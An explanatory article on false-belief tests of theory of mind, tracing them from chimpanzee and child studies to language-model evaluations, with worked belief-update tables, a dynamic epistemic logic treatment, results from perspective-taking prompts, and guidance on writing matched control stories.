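# Testing whether AI systems track unseen actions and attribute false beliefs and intentions to others

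## False belief as a test of understanding other minds

In a false-belief test, the test-taker makes a prediction about someone who holds a mistaken belief. In the best-known version, a character puts an object in one place and leaves the room, a second character moves it, and the test-taker has to say where the first character will look on returning. The right answer is the original place, even though the test-taker knows the object has moved. Developmental psychologists built the test for young children in the early 1980s, and others have since tried versions of it on adults, apes and, more recently, language models. In related tests of attributing intentions, the test-taker explains why someone did something. Researchers use both kinds of test to look for theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict or explain behaviour.

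### From chimpanzees to mistaken beliefs

The term "theory of mind" comes from research on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) defined having a theory of mind as attributing mental states to oneself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because anyone who assumes they exist can use them to predict what others will do. The theory need not be accurate or complete. The states it covers include purpose, which Premack and Woodruff thought people impute most widely, as well as knowledge, belief, doubt, guessing and pretending.

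Some psychologists now want to stop using "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute mental states. Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024), in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, propose calling the ability "mentalizing" and keeping "theory of mind" for a person's everyday ideas about how minds work. François Quesque argues in The Transmitter's *The case for redefining ‘theory of mind’* that a person either has a theory or doesn't, whereas people vary in how well they work out what others think. Research on language models still mostly uses "theory of mind" for the ability.

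Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. They showed her four short videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas. The bananas were overhead, outside the bars, behind a box, or behind a box full of cement blocks. The trainer froze each tape near its end, gave her two photographs, one of which showed the solution, and left the room to avoid cueing her. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on the problem with the cement blocks. Premack and Woodruff suggested that she thought the man wanted the bananas and knew how to get them.

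They also considered how she might have succeeded without any such idea. She could have matched objects in the photograph to objects on the tape, but they had put every object into every scene. She could have recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the picture that completed it. Or she could have picked what she would have done herself, which would require her to understand the man's purpose but not what he knew. They conceded that this experiment could not distinguish their own explanation from the last two.

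In *Beliefs about Beliefs*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1978) proposed testing whether a subject can predict the actions of someone with a false belief, and two other philosophers commenting on the same article, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman, proposed much the same test. Suppose a man wants his keys and correctly believes that they are in the drawer. One observer predicts that he will open the drawer because he believes the keys are there. Another ignores his beliefs and assumes that people go where the things they want are. Both predict the drawer, so no number of such cases can tell the two observers apart. If the man's wife moves the keys to a hook while he is out, the first observer still predicts the drawer, but the second predicts the hook. Predicting from a character's beliefs gives a different answer from predicting from the facts only when those beliefs are mistaken.

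The argument concerns only belief, not desire, because even an observer who predicts that the man will look on the hook has understood that he wants his keys. This is one reason intentions need separate tests.

Dennett got the idea for a false-belief test from a puppet show in 1964, according to Neurodiving's *An Intellectualist Fossil*, the notes to a podcast interview with him. In a Punch and Judy show, Punch gets ready to throw a box off a cliff, thinking Judy is inside, and the children squeal because they have seen her climb out. Dennett also concluded that testers should watch for spontaneous behaviour such as laughter and avoid verbal questions, which he thought would make the results impossible to interpret. Psychologists adopted the test but ignored this advice. Researchers usually test language models with a written story followed by a question, the kind of verbal test he distrusted.

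### Maxi, Sally and the Smarties tube

According to OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, primatologists at first answered Premack and Woodruff's question about chimpanzees with "no" and set it aside. Researchers on child development took it up. In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the experiment from which most later tests derive. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) retells its story, in which Maxi and his mother store chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother takes the chocolate out, eats a piece, puts the rest in a green cupboard and goes out. The children had to say where Maxi would look for the chocolate when he returned, and the correct answer is the blue cupboard.

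Wimmer and Perner told children aged three to nine two stories of this kind and counted a child as correct only if they pointed to the object's original place in both. None of the three- to four-year-olds did so, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Forgetting explains little of the four- to six-year-olds' failure, since only about 20% of their errors coincided with a failure to remember where the object had been at first, according to the abstract reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*.

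In a less famous but at least as informative part of the experiment, the stories continued, and the main character wanted either to tell a friend the truth about where the object was or to deceive a rival. A boy who wrongly thinks the chocolate is still in the blue cupboard will send his friend there and his rival to the green one, where the chocolate actually is. Children who had answered the first question correctly also predicted what the character would say 85% of the time, whatever their age. They could reason onward from the mistaken belief, which would be hard for someone who had only learned to name the first hiding place.

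Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the story in 1985 and acted it out with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk, Anne moves it to her own box, and Sally returns. The experimenter then asks, "Where will Sally look for her marble?" The correct answer is in the basket. Twenty-three of 27 children without a diagnosis answered correctly, as did 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome, but only 4 of 20 autistic children did. Psychologists still argue over what to conclude about autism from the last result. The format became standard, and stories that use it are called unexpected transfer stories.

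The other common format, unexpected contents, dates from 1987, when Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer showed children a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets. The child says that there are Smarties inside. The experimenter opens the tube to show that it holds a pencil, closes it again, and asks what another child, who has not looked inside, will think is in it. The correct answer is Smarties, but three-year-olds tend to say a pencil. Many also say a pencil when asked what they had thought before the tube was opened, even though they said Smarties seconds earlier. They seem to have difficulty with mistaken beliefs in general, including their own. Sally's belief was true but has gone out of date, so the test-taker must keep track of what she saw, whereas the other child's belief about the tube was never true, and the test-taker must work out what the label would lead a newcomer to expect.

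All of these questions concern first-order beliefs, which are beliefs about the world, such as Maxi's belief that the chocolate is in the blue cupboard. A second-order belief is a belief about what someone else believes. *Can theory of mind deficits be measured reliably*, a paper on people with Alzheimer's dementia, describes a small change to the Maxi story that tests understanding of second-order beliefs. The boy secretly watches his mother move the object, and the question is where she thinks he will look. She does not know that he saw her, so she expects him to look in the old place, although he will look in the new one. A test-taker who considers only the boy's belief, or only where the object is, therefore gets the question wrong. Beliefs can be nested further, but Premack and Woodruff suggest that people become uncomfortable at about four steps.

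### Two conditions for a valid test

Psychologists have devised many other tests of theory of mind, but a good number may measure something else. François Quesque and Yves Rossetti reviewed the classic ones in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* (2020) and found that most do not require the test-taker to represent another person's mental state, and that some require no thought about mental states at all. Later work on language models has widely adopted their two conditions for a valid test.

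The first is that the mental state in question must differ from the test-taker's own. Quesque and Rossetti call this "non-merging". *FANToM* (2023), a set of test conversations for language models, gives the example of a television remote control. If you and I both think the remote is on the sofa, and you tell a questioner that I think it is there, the questioner cannot know whether you considered my belief or simply reported yours. This refines Dennett's argument by requiring the character's belief to differ from the test-taker's, so the test-taker must know the true state of affairs. A child who had missed the transfer along with Maxi could name the blue cupboard just by reporting their own belief.

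The second condition, labeled "mentalizing", is that no simpler process may explain success on the test. Confusingly, Quesque's later group used the same word for the ability as a whole. *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety* notes that Quesque and Rossetti judged false-belief tests an adequate measure by these standards. But their judgment applies to the type of test, and a simpler process can still explain success on a particular version.

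Research on children has been troubled by one alternative explanation for correct answers. Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues, in *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind*, propose that many young children rely on a rule that someone who did not see the change does not know about it, and that someone who does not know will get it wrong. When the chocolate can be in only two places, getting it wrong means going to the empty one, which is where Maxi left it. The child therefore answers correctly without any notion of what Maxi believes. With a third box there are two wrong places, and the rule cannot choose between them. Medical Xpress' *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs* (2021) reports tests with more than two locations, which suggest that children reliably understand false beliefs only at six or seven, two or three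 years later than usually thought. Other psychologists hold that infants under two can pass if the test makes no demands on language. So even for children, whom psychologists have tested in this way for over forty years, the age at which a correct answer shows an understanding of belief depends on how the experimenter set up the boxes. Much of the work of designing a good test is getting such details right, including matched control stories in which the character does see the move.

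### How a language model takes the test

A language model learns from a very large body of text to assign a probability to every possible continuation of a passage. Researchers can type in psychologists' stories with little change and get the model's answer in either of two ways.

One method is to stop the story just before the word that says where a character thinks an object is. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote passages in which, for example, Sean puts a book in a box and leaves, Anna moves it to a basket, and Sean returns. The last sentence stops at "Sean thinks the book is in the". They then compared the probabilities of the two places by calculating log p(box) − log p(basket). The result is positive if the model gives the box, the correct answer here, the higher probability, and negative if it gives the basket the higher probability.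 If the model gave "box" a probability of 0.6 and "basket" 0.2, the difference in natural logarithms would be about 1.1. This method needs access to the probabilities, which are always available from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

The other way is to ask the model a question and let it write an answer. The model produces the answer piece by piece, choosing each piece according to the probabilities and adding it to the text before choosing the next. The tester or a program then decides whether the answer is correct. With either method, each story can be presented without the earlier ones. Trott and colleagues presented every passage separately and left the model's parameters unchanged, so it could not learn from one trial to the next the way a child in a laboratory might.

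Many current systems are reasoning models. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to write out intermediate steps before they answer (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*). For a false-belief story, the steps might list who was in the room when the object moved. This text is useful to a tester, but companies often show only a summary of it, and the written steps do not always include the considerations that produced the answer.

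### A test-taker that has read about the test

Unlike a four-year-old who hears the Maxi story, a language model has very probably been trained on Wimmer and Perner's paper, along with textbooks, lecture notes and web pages that tell the story of Sally and Anne and give the answer. It may therefore complete "Sally will look in the" with "basket" from memory alone. This problem, data contamination, is a new form of the explanation by familiar sequences that Premack and Woodruff could not exclude for Sarah. It is a more serious threat here, because Sarah had at least never seen anyone solve the problems on the tapes. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) invokes the second of Quesque and Rossetti's conditions because a model may answer correctly by matching the question to similar examples in its training text. Trott and colleagues wrote new stories, and de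 Haan and colleagues wrote new variations on published ones. Using new text rules out word-for-word recall, but it is less effective against a model that has learned the usual plot, in which somebody leaves, something moves, and the answer is the first place.

The condition that the attributed belief must differ from the test-taker's own is also harder to apply to language models. To pass, a child who has watched the marble go into the box must resist answering from that knowledge. A language model reads the whole story, including the parts that Sally missed. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) calls this "omniscient knowledge" and argues that it makes it hard to tell whether a response reflects the character's belief or the model's access to the full text. The worry seems overstated for a simple transfer story, since a model that merely reported the facts would name the box and fail. It is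 more serious for long conversations, where the model must work out which parts each character heard. It remains unclear whether a model has anything like the child's own view of where the marble is, or only a text that mentions both places.

Failing the false-belief test is also ambiguous because, as Trott and colleagues acknowledge in repeating an old complaint, passing it takes more than reasoning about beliefs. A child has to follow two characters, remember both hiding places, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. A three-year-old may fail at any of these. A language model has access to the full text, so it doesn't need to remember the story as a child does, but it may fail because of wording that no child would notice.

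Psychologists trust the test partly because people who do well on it tend to do well again when retested, and because, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues note, scores correlate with abilities such as detecting lies, understanding non-literal language and avoiding social blunders. These correlations were found in humans, who develop the abilities together. They may not hold for language models, which acquired all of their abilities from text, so researchers have to establish them separately.

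## Working out who believes what after an unseen action

Before a tester can score an answer, someone has to work out the reference answer, which the test counts as correct. For the Sally-Anne story, this is so easy that people don't notice they are following a procedure. It is harder when someone is watching through a window, or when a message reaches one character and not another, and even test writers make mistakes. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, had to correct wrong answers to second-order questions in ToMi, a widely used set of stories that a program builds from templates.

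### The update rule

The tester lists the story's events in order and notes beside each one its witness set, the characters who observe it. The tester then goes through the list, keeping a separate record of what each character believes. A character's record is updated only for events that the character observes or hears about, even if other events have changed the world.

A second-order question needs a further record, such as one of what Mei believes Ravi believes. An event changes this record only if Mei knows of the event and believes, rightly or wrongly, that Ravi observed it too. If she is wrong, this record changes but the record of Ravi's own beliefs does not.

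The rule assumes that people keep believing what they last had reason to believe unless they come to believe something to the contrary. Braüner (2013) calls this a "principle of inertia" in *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in False-Belief Tasks*. His formal proof that Sally still believes the marble is in the basket needs an explicit premise that, when she returns, she does not believe it has gone. Most stories don't state this premise.

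Suppose Ravi and Mei share an office. Ravi puts a folder in a drawer while Mei watches, and then he leaves. Mei moves the folder to a cabinet and shuts both the drawer and the cabinet. The table gives the answers for four versions of what happens during or after the move.

| Version | Actual place | Ravi's belief | Mei's belief | Mei's belief about Ravi's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravi is away during the move | Cabinet | Drawer | Cabinet | Drawer |
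| Ravi watches through a window, unseen by Mei | Cabinet | Cabinet | Cabinet | Drawer |
| Ravi is away, and Mei tells him later | Cabinet | Cabinet | Cabinet | Cabinet |
| Ravi is away, then finds the drawer open and empty while Mei looks on | Cabinet | Not in the drawer, place unknown | Cabinet | Not in the drawer, place unknown |

The folder's actual location and Mei's belief about it are the same in every version, so questions about them can check whether a model has followed the story but not whether it distinguishes the versions. When Ravi watches through the window, he is right about where the folder is, so a model that ignores beliefs can still answer a question about his belief correctly. In that version, only the question about what Mei thinks Ravi believes separates such a model from one that has kept track of beliefs.

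Telling someone something and finding something out are also events, each with its own set of witnesses. If a colleague phones Ravi about the folder and Mei never hears of the call, Ravi believes it is in the cabinet and Mei still thinks he believes it is in the drawer. Mei also keeps that belief if Ravi finds the drawer empty after she has gone home. If a story includes only "Ravi found out later", readers can therefore work out what Ravi believes but not what Mei thinks he believes.

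### The same derivation in logic

Dynamic epistemic logic is a branch of logic for calculating how events change what people know and believe. Bolander used it in *Seeing is Believing* to derive the answers to false-belief stories, aiming to let a machine do the same. Dissing and Bolander later ran this kind of reasoning system on a humanoid robot in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2020).

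The logic represents a situation as a set of worlds, or ways things might be, joined by arrows. Ravi's arrows lead from a world to the worlds he considers possible when he is in it, and he believes whatever is true in all of those worlds. Just after he leaves the office, there is only one world, w, and in it the folder is in the drawer. Each character has an arrow from w back to w, since neither considers any other world possible.

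An event model has the same form, with events in place of worlds. An event can have a precondition, which must hold for it to happen, and a postcondition, which it makes true. Modelling Mei's unseen move takes two events, neither with a precondition. The first is the move itself, with the postcondition that the folder is in the cabinet and no longer in the drawer. In the second, nothing happens. Mei's arrow from the move leads back to the move, because she knows what she is doing. Ravi's arrow from the move leads to the second event, because he thinks nothing has happened. Both characters' arrows from the second event lead back to it.

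An operation called the product update combines the situation with the event model:

1. Pair every world with every event whose precondition holds in it. This gives (w, move) and (w, nothing).
2. Apply the postconditions. The folder is in the cabinet in (w, move) and still in the drawer in (w, nothing).
3. Give a character an arrow from one pair to another exactly when that character had an arrow between the two worlds and also has one between the two events.

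The actual world is now (w, move). Ravi's arrow leads from it to (w, nothing), so he believes the folder is in the drawer. Mei's arrow leads back to (w, move), so she believes it is in the cabinet. For her belief about his belief, follow her arrow and then his, which again ends at the drawer. If d stands for "the folder is in the drawer", c for "the folder is in the cabinet" and B for "believes", the result is

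c ∧ B_Mei c ∧ B_Ravi d ∧ B_Mei B_Ravi d.

Longer chains of belief work the same way, with one more arrow to follow at each step.

Bolander points out a flaw in this derivation. Ravi's ignorance is part of the event model, so if the story is changed so that he stays in the office and sees the move, the same model still implies that he believes the folder is in the drawer. The formalism would therefore pass the false-belief test but fail this true-belief control.

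### Why a hidden watcher needs a third event

The version with the window is harder to formalise. Bolander analyses it using a story like the second-order version of Maxi's, in which John peeks through a window while Mary moves the chocolate. In the office version, the calculation has to result in Ravi believing that the folder is in the cabinet and Mei believing that Ravi thinks it is in the drawer.

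Two events cannot do this. Both characters know that the folder has moved, so each one's arrow must lead from the event that actually happens to a move. If the model contains only one move, both arrows lead from it back to itself. Following Mei's arrow and then Ravi's therefore ends at the move, so Mei believes that Ravi knows. Pointing Ravi's arrow at the event in which nothing happens would represent her belief about him correctly but his own belief incorrectly, because the same arrow serves for both. Bolander proves the point in general for second-order and deeper false beliefs, assuming that everyone's beliefs start out settled and shared and nobody ends up with contradictory ones.

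The remedy is a second copy of the move, with the same physical effect but a different observer.

| Event | Ravi's arrow leads to | Mei's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Move with Ravi watching (what actually happens) | The same event | Move without Ravi watching |
| Move without Ravi watching | Nothing happens | The same event |
| Nothing happens | The same event | The same event |

Now Mei's arrow leads from the actual event to the move that Ravi misses, and Ravi's arrow leads from there to the event in which nothing happens. So Mei believes that Ravi thinks the folder is in the drawer. Ravi's arrow from the actual event stays where it is, so he knows the folder is not in the drawer.

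Bolander objects that whoever writes down the three events has already worked out the answer, since the story mentions only the chocolate being moved. He proposes conditional arrows instead. Ravi's arrow leads from the move back to itself if he can see Mei, and to the event in which nothing happens if he cannot. Each world then specifies who can see whom, so Ravi can see Mei in the actual world but not in the world that Mei takes to be actual. With conditional arrows, two events are enough for the ordinary story, its control and the version with a hidden watcher, whereas a general model of an action with fixed arrows needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 events for n characters.

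Someone writing test stories by hand should record, at each point in the story, who is watching and who each character thinks is watching, then derive the characters' beliefs from that record.

### Ignorance, suspicion and undecided stories

When Ravi opens the empty drawer, he stops having a false belief, but he does not learn where the folder is. His arrows lead to the worlds he considers possible. If he has a false belief about where the folder is, it is in the same wrong place in all those worlds, and if he is ignorant, its place varies between them. *Towards Symbolic Factual Change in DEL* (Gattinger, 2019) gives a clear example. A coin lies heads up in view of two people, someone tosses it again, and only one of them sees the result. The other has no false belief about the coin, because she knows about the toss and considers both results possible. If she had not noticed the toss, she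 would still believe the coin was heads up, and she would be wrong half the time.

So what a character believes after an unseen action depends on whether they know that something happened. Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, makes the same distinction with a man who phones a post office to ask whether a parcel is there. People elsewhere who don't know about the call think that nothing has happened. Someone standing next to him hears the question but not the answer, so they know that he has learned something but not what.

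A question with two options is a poor test of whether a model recognizes that someone doesn't know something. If the options are the drawer and the cabinet, Ravi could pick the cabinet after seeing the empty drawer simply because it is the only option left, and a model could give that answer without working out what he knows. The test needs a third place or an option such as "he doesn't know".

The product update also fails in the two versions where Ravi learns that he was wrong. When Mei tells him the truth, for example, the standard treatment of an announcement makes what she says a precondition, so the update keeps only worlds where the folder is in the cabinet. This removes the only world Ravi considered possible, where the folder is in the drawer, so his arrows no longer reach any world. Since he believes whatever is true in every world his arrows reach, he now believes everything, including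 contradictions. Bolander notes that revising a false belief takes a richer kind of model, a plausibility model, which ranks worlds by how likely the character thinks they are and keeps the less likely ones available. The informal rule avoids this problem because it overwrites the old entry.

Suspicion lies between false belief and ignorance. If Sally knows that Anne wants the marble for herself, she might guess on her return that Anne has taken it. Bolander mentions this possibility in a footnote but sets it aside on the ground that the Sally-Anne story implicitly excludes such reasoning. Braüner's premise that Sally has no belief to the contrary would also then be false. A model that answers "Sally may suspect it is in the box" has arguably reasoned further than the test's designers did, and a tester who gives the mover an obvious motive should expect such answers.

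Other stories leave the answer open by accident. Sclar and colleagues describe a ToMi template in which Oliver and Ethan are in the front yard and an object is in a basket. Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver moves the object to another container. The question is where Ethan thinks the object is, and ToMi's answer is always the basket. When the object was a hat and the new container a box, 80% of the people they asked agreed. When the object was an apple and the container a pantry, only 20% did, presumably because pantries are usually near kitchens, where Ethan was. The sample was only 20 people, but the difference is large. The template doesn't specify where the basket is, so readers must infer its location from several sentences and an unstated rule that characters stay where they are unless the story mentions a move. Sclar and colleagues fixed the stories by adding a sentence giving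 the container's location each time a character moves an object.

Another weak point is the assumption that characters notice whatever happens where they are. ToMi assumes this of everyone in a room, which is reasonable for a small kitchen. But as Sclar and colleagues point out, being in the USA doesn't make Anne a witness to everything that happens there. A character can also miss an event because they are asleep, on the phone or facing the wall. If the answer depends on somebody noticing an event, the story should say that they noticed it.

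### Seeing and believing tested separately

The update rule has two parts: working out who observed each event, and working out what they believe as a result. An ordinary false-belief question tests both at once, so you can't tell from a wrong answer which part went wrong. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested the parts separately in *Perceptions to Beliefs*. They took ToMi and FANToM, a set of conversations that people leave and rejoin, and labelled every sentence or remark with the characters who perceived it. They then gave two tasks to eight language models, all since superseded.

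In one test, the model itself had to list the perceivers of each sentence. Average accuracy was 78% on the ToMi stories and 93% on the conversations, and for most models it hardly depended on whether the story involved a false belief. In the other test, the model received the correct list of perceivers and had to answer the usual question about belief. The list often made no difference to accuracy and sometimes lowered it, although it should have made the question much easier.

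The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the ToMi false-belief stories for the five models Jung and colleagues studied in most depth. For the last column, before the model saw the question, a program used the correct labels to remove every sentence about events the character had not perceived.

| Model | Naming who perceived each sentence | Belief question, unaided | Belief question, with correct perceivers listed | Belief question, with unperceived sentences removed |
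|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 95.0 | 78.0 | 72.3 | 99.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 90.4 | 86.3 | 99.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 88.6 | 27.7 | 38.4 | 98.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.8 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 98.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.7 | 59.7 | 60.7 | 97.0 |

Jung and colleagues conclude that the models could tell who saw what but were poor at inferring beliefs from this, particularly at disregarding information the character lacked. They compare this to weak inhibitory control in children, who have difficulty holding back a response that the situation invites.

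Claude 3 Sonnet fits that description well, but Llama 3 does not. Llama 3 answered 80% of the questions correctly from the plain story, so its fall to 32% can hardly come from an inability to connect seeing with believing. The lists may have confused it because Jung and colleagues supplied them in JSON, a data format full of brackets and quotation marks. Their last condition removed the sentences about events the character had not perceived and put the rest into ordinary prose, so some of the improvement may have come from the text being easier to read.

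It is also unclear whether the last column measures false-belief tracking. With the move gone from the text, the model has no information that the character lacks, so it can answer by reporting where the object is. A valid false-belief test is supposed to rule this out. Scores of 97% and above show that these models could locate an object in a short story, and that the sentence describing the unseen move had been causing errors.

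Removing sentences helped less on the conversations, where a model got credit only if it correctly answered five kinds of question about the same piece of information. GPT-4o rose from 0.6% to 57.1%, but Claude 3 Sonnet rose only from 0.9% to 5.8%. On the true-belief ToMi stories, four of the five models did worse after the removal than with the lists. GPT-4o scored 85% with the lists and 66% after the removal, although the character knew everything left in the text.

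### Supplying the first step

Several methods for improving models' answers carry out part of the update rule for the model. They are also useful as experiments, because if a model succeeds once a method does one step for it, that step was probably part of the difficulty.

SymbolicToM, which Sclar and colleagues built, tracks who believes what almost entirely outside the language model that answers the question. It reads the story a sentence at a time and keeps a graph of the actual situation, with lines joining characters, objects, containers and rooms. When a sentence changes the situation, the characters connected to that change in the graph count as witnesses. The program also keeps a graph for each character's beliefs and for each chain of beliefs, such as Bob's beliefs about Alice's beliefs. It updates each of these graphs only when everyone whose beliefs it represents is a witness.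 To answer where Bob thinks Alice will look for the celery, it finds the graph for that chain, retrieves the sentences behind it, and gives them to the language model with the simpler question "Where is the celery?"

With this help, GPT-3's average on ToMi rose by 38 percentage points to 92%, and GPT-3.5 gained 78 points on second-order false-belief questions. On longer stories that joined two false-belief episodes, GPT-4's score rose from 58% to 100%. Not all of these gains came from correcting mistakes about belief. GPT-3.5 had scored 1% on the longer stories because it kept replying that the text did not contain the answer.

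SymbolicToM's update rule would fail with a hidden watcher because it uses a single witness set for every chain of beliefs and doesn't track who Mei believes is watching. If the program counts Ravi, who is at the window, as a witness, it wrongly updates what Mei thinks he believes, and if it doesn't count him, it wrongly leaves his own belief unchanged. ToMi contains no hidden watchers, so SymbolicToM's scores on it don't reflect this failure.

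Perspective-taking prompts have the language model do the filtering itself. With SimToM, the best known of them, the model first picks out the events a character knows about, then answers from those alone. Jung and colleagues devised a similar method, PercepToM, in which the model lists who perceives what each sentence describes, and a program removes the sentences describing events the character missed. With both methods, any mistake in the filtering carries over to the answer. Llama 3 scored 98% on false-belief ToMi stories when the program used correct labels but 74% when it used the model's own, which was lower than its score with no help.

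Results for such prompts also vary considerably between studies. Jung and colleagues report 45% for GPT-4o with SimToM on ToMi false-belief questions, and Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, report 88%. The two groups used different selections of ToMi questions, and neither figure is strong evidence on its own.

In August 2026, Jeon and Lee proposed leaving the unseen events in the text and having the model state that the character does not know about them. They first added "Liam does not know that" by hand before each event that Liam had missed. Accuracy rose substantially on false-belief stories and did not fall on true-belief ones. Their prompt, PICTURE, asks the model to work out what the character does and does not know and then think step by step. A second request extracts the answer.

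Across three sets of stories and four models, PICTURE beat the best rival prompt on false-belief questions by an average of 7.3 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the gain was 1.4 points on ToMi and 11.9 on FANToM's conversations, which contain more information for a model to keep separate. The main comparison covers two sizes of Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, all at least two years old by then. Current reasoning models may already do some of what the prompt instructs.

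Jeon and Lee also read GPT-3.5's intermediate text for 50 false-belief questions from ToMi. With SimToM, the model treated an event the character had missed as known in 18% of the questions, and an event the character had seen as unknown in 30%. With PICTURE, the figures were 2% and 6%. The sample is small, but SimToM's filter more often removed too much of the story than too little. If the model discards the sentence that places the radish in the crate, it can no longer answer that Liam will look there.

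The written reasoning can be muddled even when the answer is right. In one example, a baker named Amaury takes a jar of raisins, and his assistant swaps it for sultanas without his noticing. Under PICTURE, GPT-3.5 first wrote that Amaury was aware of the swap, then that according to the story he did not notice it, and finally gave the correct answer, raisins.

PICTURE's gains are better evidence about belief than gains from deletion, because the prompt still contains the true location and the model must avoid giving it as the answer. The model must also infer from "Liam does not know that Owen moved the radish" that Liam still thinks the radish is in the crate, a step that deletion makes unnecessary. Second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about beliefs, remained harder. On one type of location question in another test set, OpenToM, GPT-3.5 with PICTURE scored 85 out of 100 for first-order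 beliefs and 62 for second-order ones.

Together, these experiments indicate that much of the older models' trouble came after they had worked out who saw what. They could usually name the witnesses, and they could find the object once the misleading sentence was removed. But they did not reliably use what they knew about the witnesses to disregard that sentence.

### Recalling an earlier belief

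A test can also ask what someone used to believe. In the version where Mei tells Ravi about the move, the question might be where he thought the folder was before she told him. The answer is the drawer, although the folder is in the cabinet and Ravi now knows it. A model that tracks only the folder's location or each character's latest belief would wrongly answer the cabinet.

The Smarties test already includes a question of this kind, when the experimenter asks children what they themselves had thought was in the tube. In Braüner's formal proofs, this question has exactly the same structure as the one about what another person will think. The child shifts to another point of view, either their own earlier one or their mother's, reasons from there that someone who sees a Smarties tube will believe it holds Smarties, and shifts back. A language model may still do better on one question than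 the other, because the wording and the tempting wrong answers differ.

To work out the reference answer, the tester has to keep a dated copy of every record instead of overwriting it. Dynamic epistemic logic in its usual form does not do this. Gattinger notes that it cannot express time and that its agents never explicitly know the past, so the tester has to calculate from the situation before Mei spoke. Methods that filter the story by character must also cut it off at the right moment. Otherwise the filtered text will include what Mei told Ravi, and the model's answer will be "the cabinet".

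## Writing a scenario and its matched controls

An item in a false-belief test consists of a story, several altered copies of it and the questions that go with them. Here is an unexpected transfer story set in Ravi and Mei's office:

> Ravi puts a folder in the drawer and takes a pen from the cabinet. Mei comes in. Ravi goes to the kitchen to make tea. While he is away, Mei moves the folder from the drawer to the cabinet and closes everything. Ravi comes back and wants to read the folder.

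The test question is "Where will Ravi look for the folder?", and the reference answer is the drawer.

The story uses a drawer and a cabinet because people keep folders in both, so neither is the better guess before the story starts. Both places close, so Ravi can't see the folder as he walks in. Making tea gives him an ordinary reason to leave, and neither place is in the kitchen. He has to want the folder when he returns, because otherwise the story gives no basis for predicting where he will look.

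The pen is there so that the story mentions the cabinet before the folder moves. Trott and colleagues used a sweater the same way in one of their stories. This lets the writer mention each place twice and choose which comes first and which comes last.

The wording of the question can also give away the answer. *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025) points out that experimenters often ask children where a character will look *first*, which suggests that the first search will fail. A test-taker who picks up that hint will choose the false-belief answer without thinking about what the character saw.

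### Comprehension checks

Two more questions check whether the model has followed the story: "Where is the folder now?" (the cabinet) and "Where was the folder at the start?" (the drawer). If the model gets either wrong, its answer about Ravi is weak evidence of how it handles beliefs. Pesch, Semenov and Carlson (2020), in *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*, asked children the same two things about a sweets box and corrected any mistakes before asking about belief.

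A check can interfere with the question it is meant to support. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested models on a story about Sam, who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". As a check, the model completes a sentence in which Sam opens the bag and sees what is in it. If that sentence stayed in the text, Sam would no longer have a false belief by the next question. Kosinski reset the model after every answer, so earlier prompts and replies did not carry over.

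Experimenters can't make a child forget the check questions before asking the test question, so the check questions can influence the child's answer. Hedger and Fabricius (2011), in *True Belief Belies False Belief*, describe an experiment in which the check questions mentioned the correct place twice as often as the wrong one. This apparently led five-and-a-half-year-olds to choose the correct place in the test question, and the researchers had to run another version without the imbalance.

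### What each control rules out

Each control changes one thing in the story and leaves the rest as close to the original as possible.

| Version | What changes | Correct answer | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Ravi watches Mei move the folder, then makes tea and comes back | Cabinet | Always naming the original place |
| Informed character | Mei phones Ravi to say the folder is in the cabinet, and he believes her | Cabinet | Treating his absence as decisive |
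| No transfer | While Ravi is away, Mei takes the folder out, reads it and puts it back | Drawer | Assuming that someone who was away must be wrong |
| Reversed places | The folder starts in the cabinet and Mei moves it to the drawer | Cabinet | Preferring the word "drawer" |
| Changed order of mention | Ravi takes the pen from the cabinet before he puts the folder in the drawer | Drawer | Choosing a place by its position in the text |

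In the informed version, the words "he believes her" are necessary. Without them a reader could reasonably wonder whether Mei is joking.

Reversing the places doesn't balance the order in which they are mentioned. In one of Kosinski's stories, John puts a cat in a basket and Mark later moves it to a box. The opening sentence lists "a box, and a basket". In the reversed version, the cat starts in the box, but the opening sentence lists the basket first. Both lists begin with the place where the cat ends up, so a model that always picked the second place would answer both false-belief questions correctly, but it would fail when John watches the move. Trott and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the order of mention separately.

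Unexpected contents stories need slightly different controls. In Kosinski's controls, Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label, or the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her what the bag contains. To reverse the story, he swapped the label and the contents. The original story mentions popcorn and chocolate equally often, and the cousin also mentions both, so a model can't find the answer by counting words.

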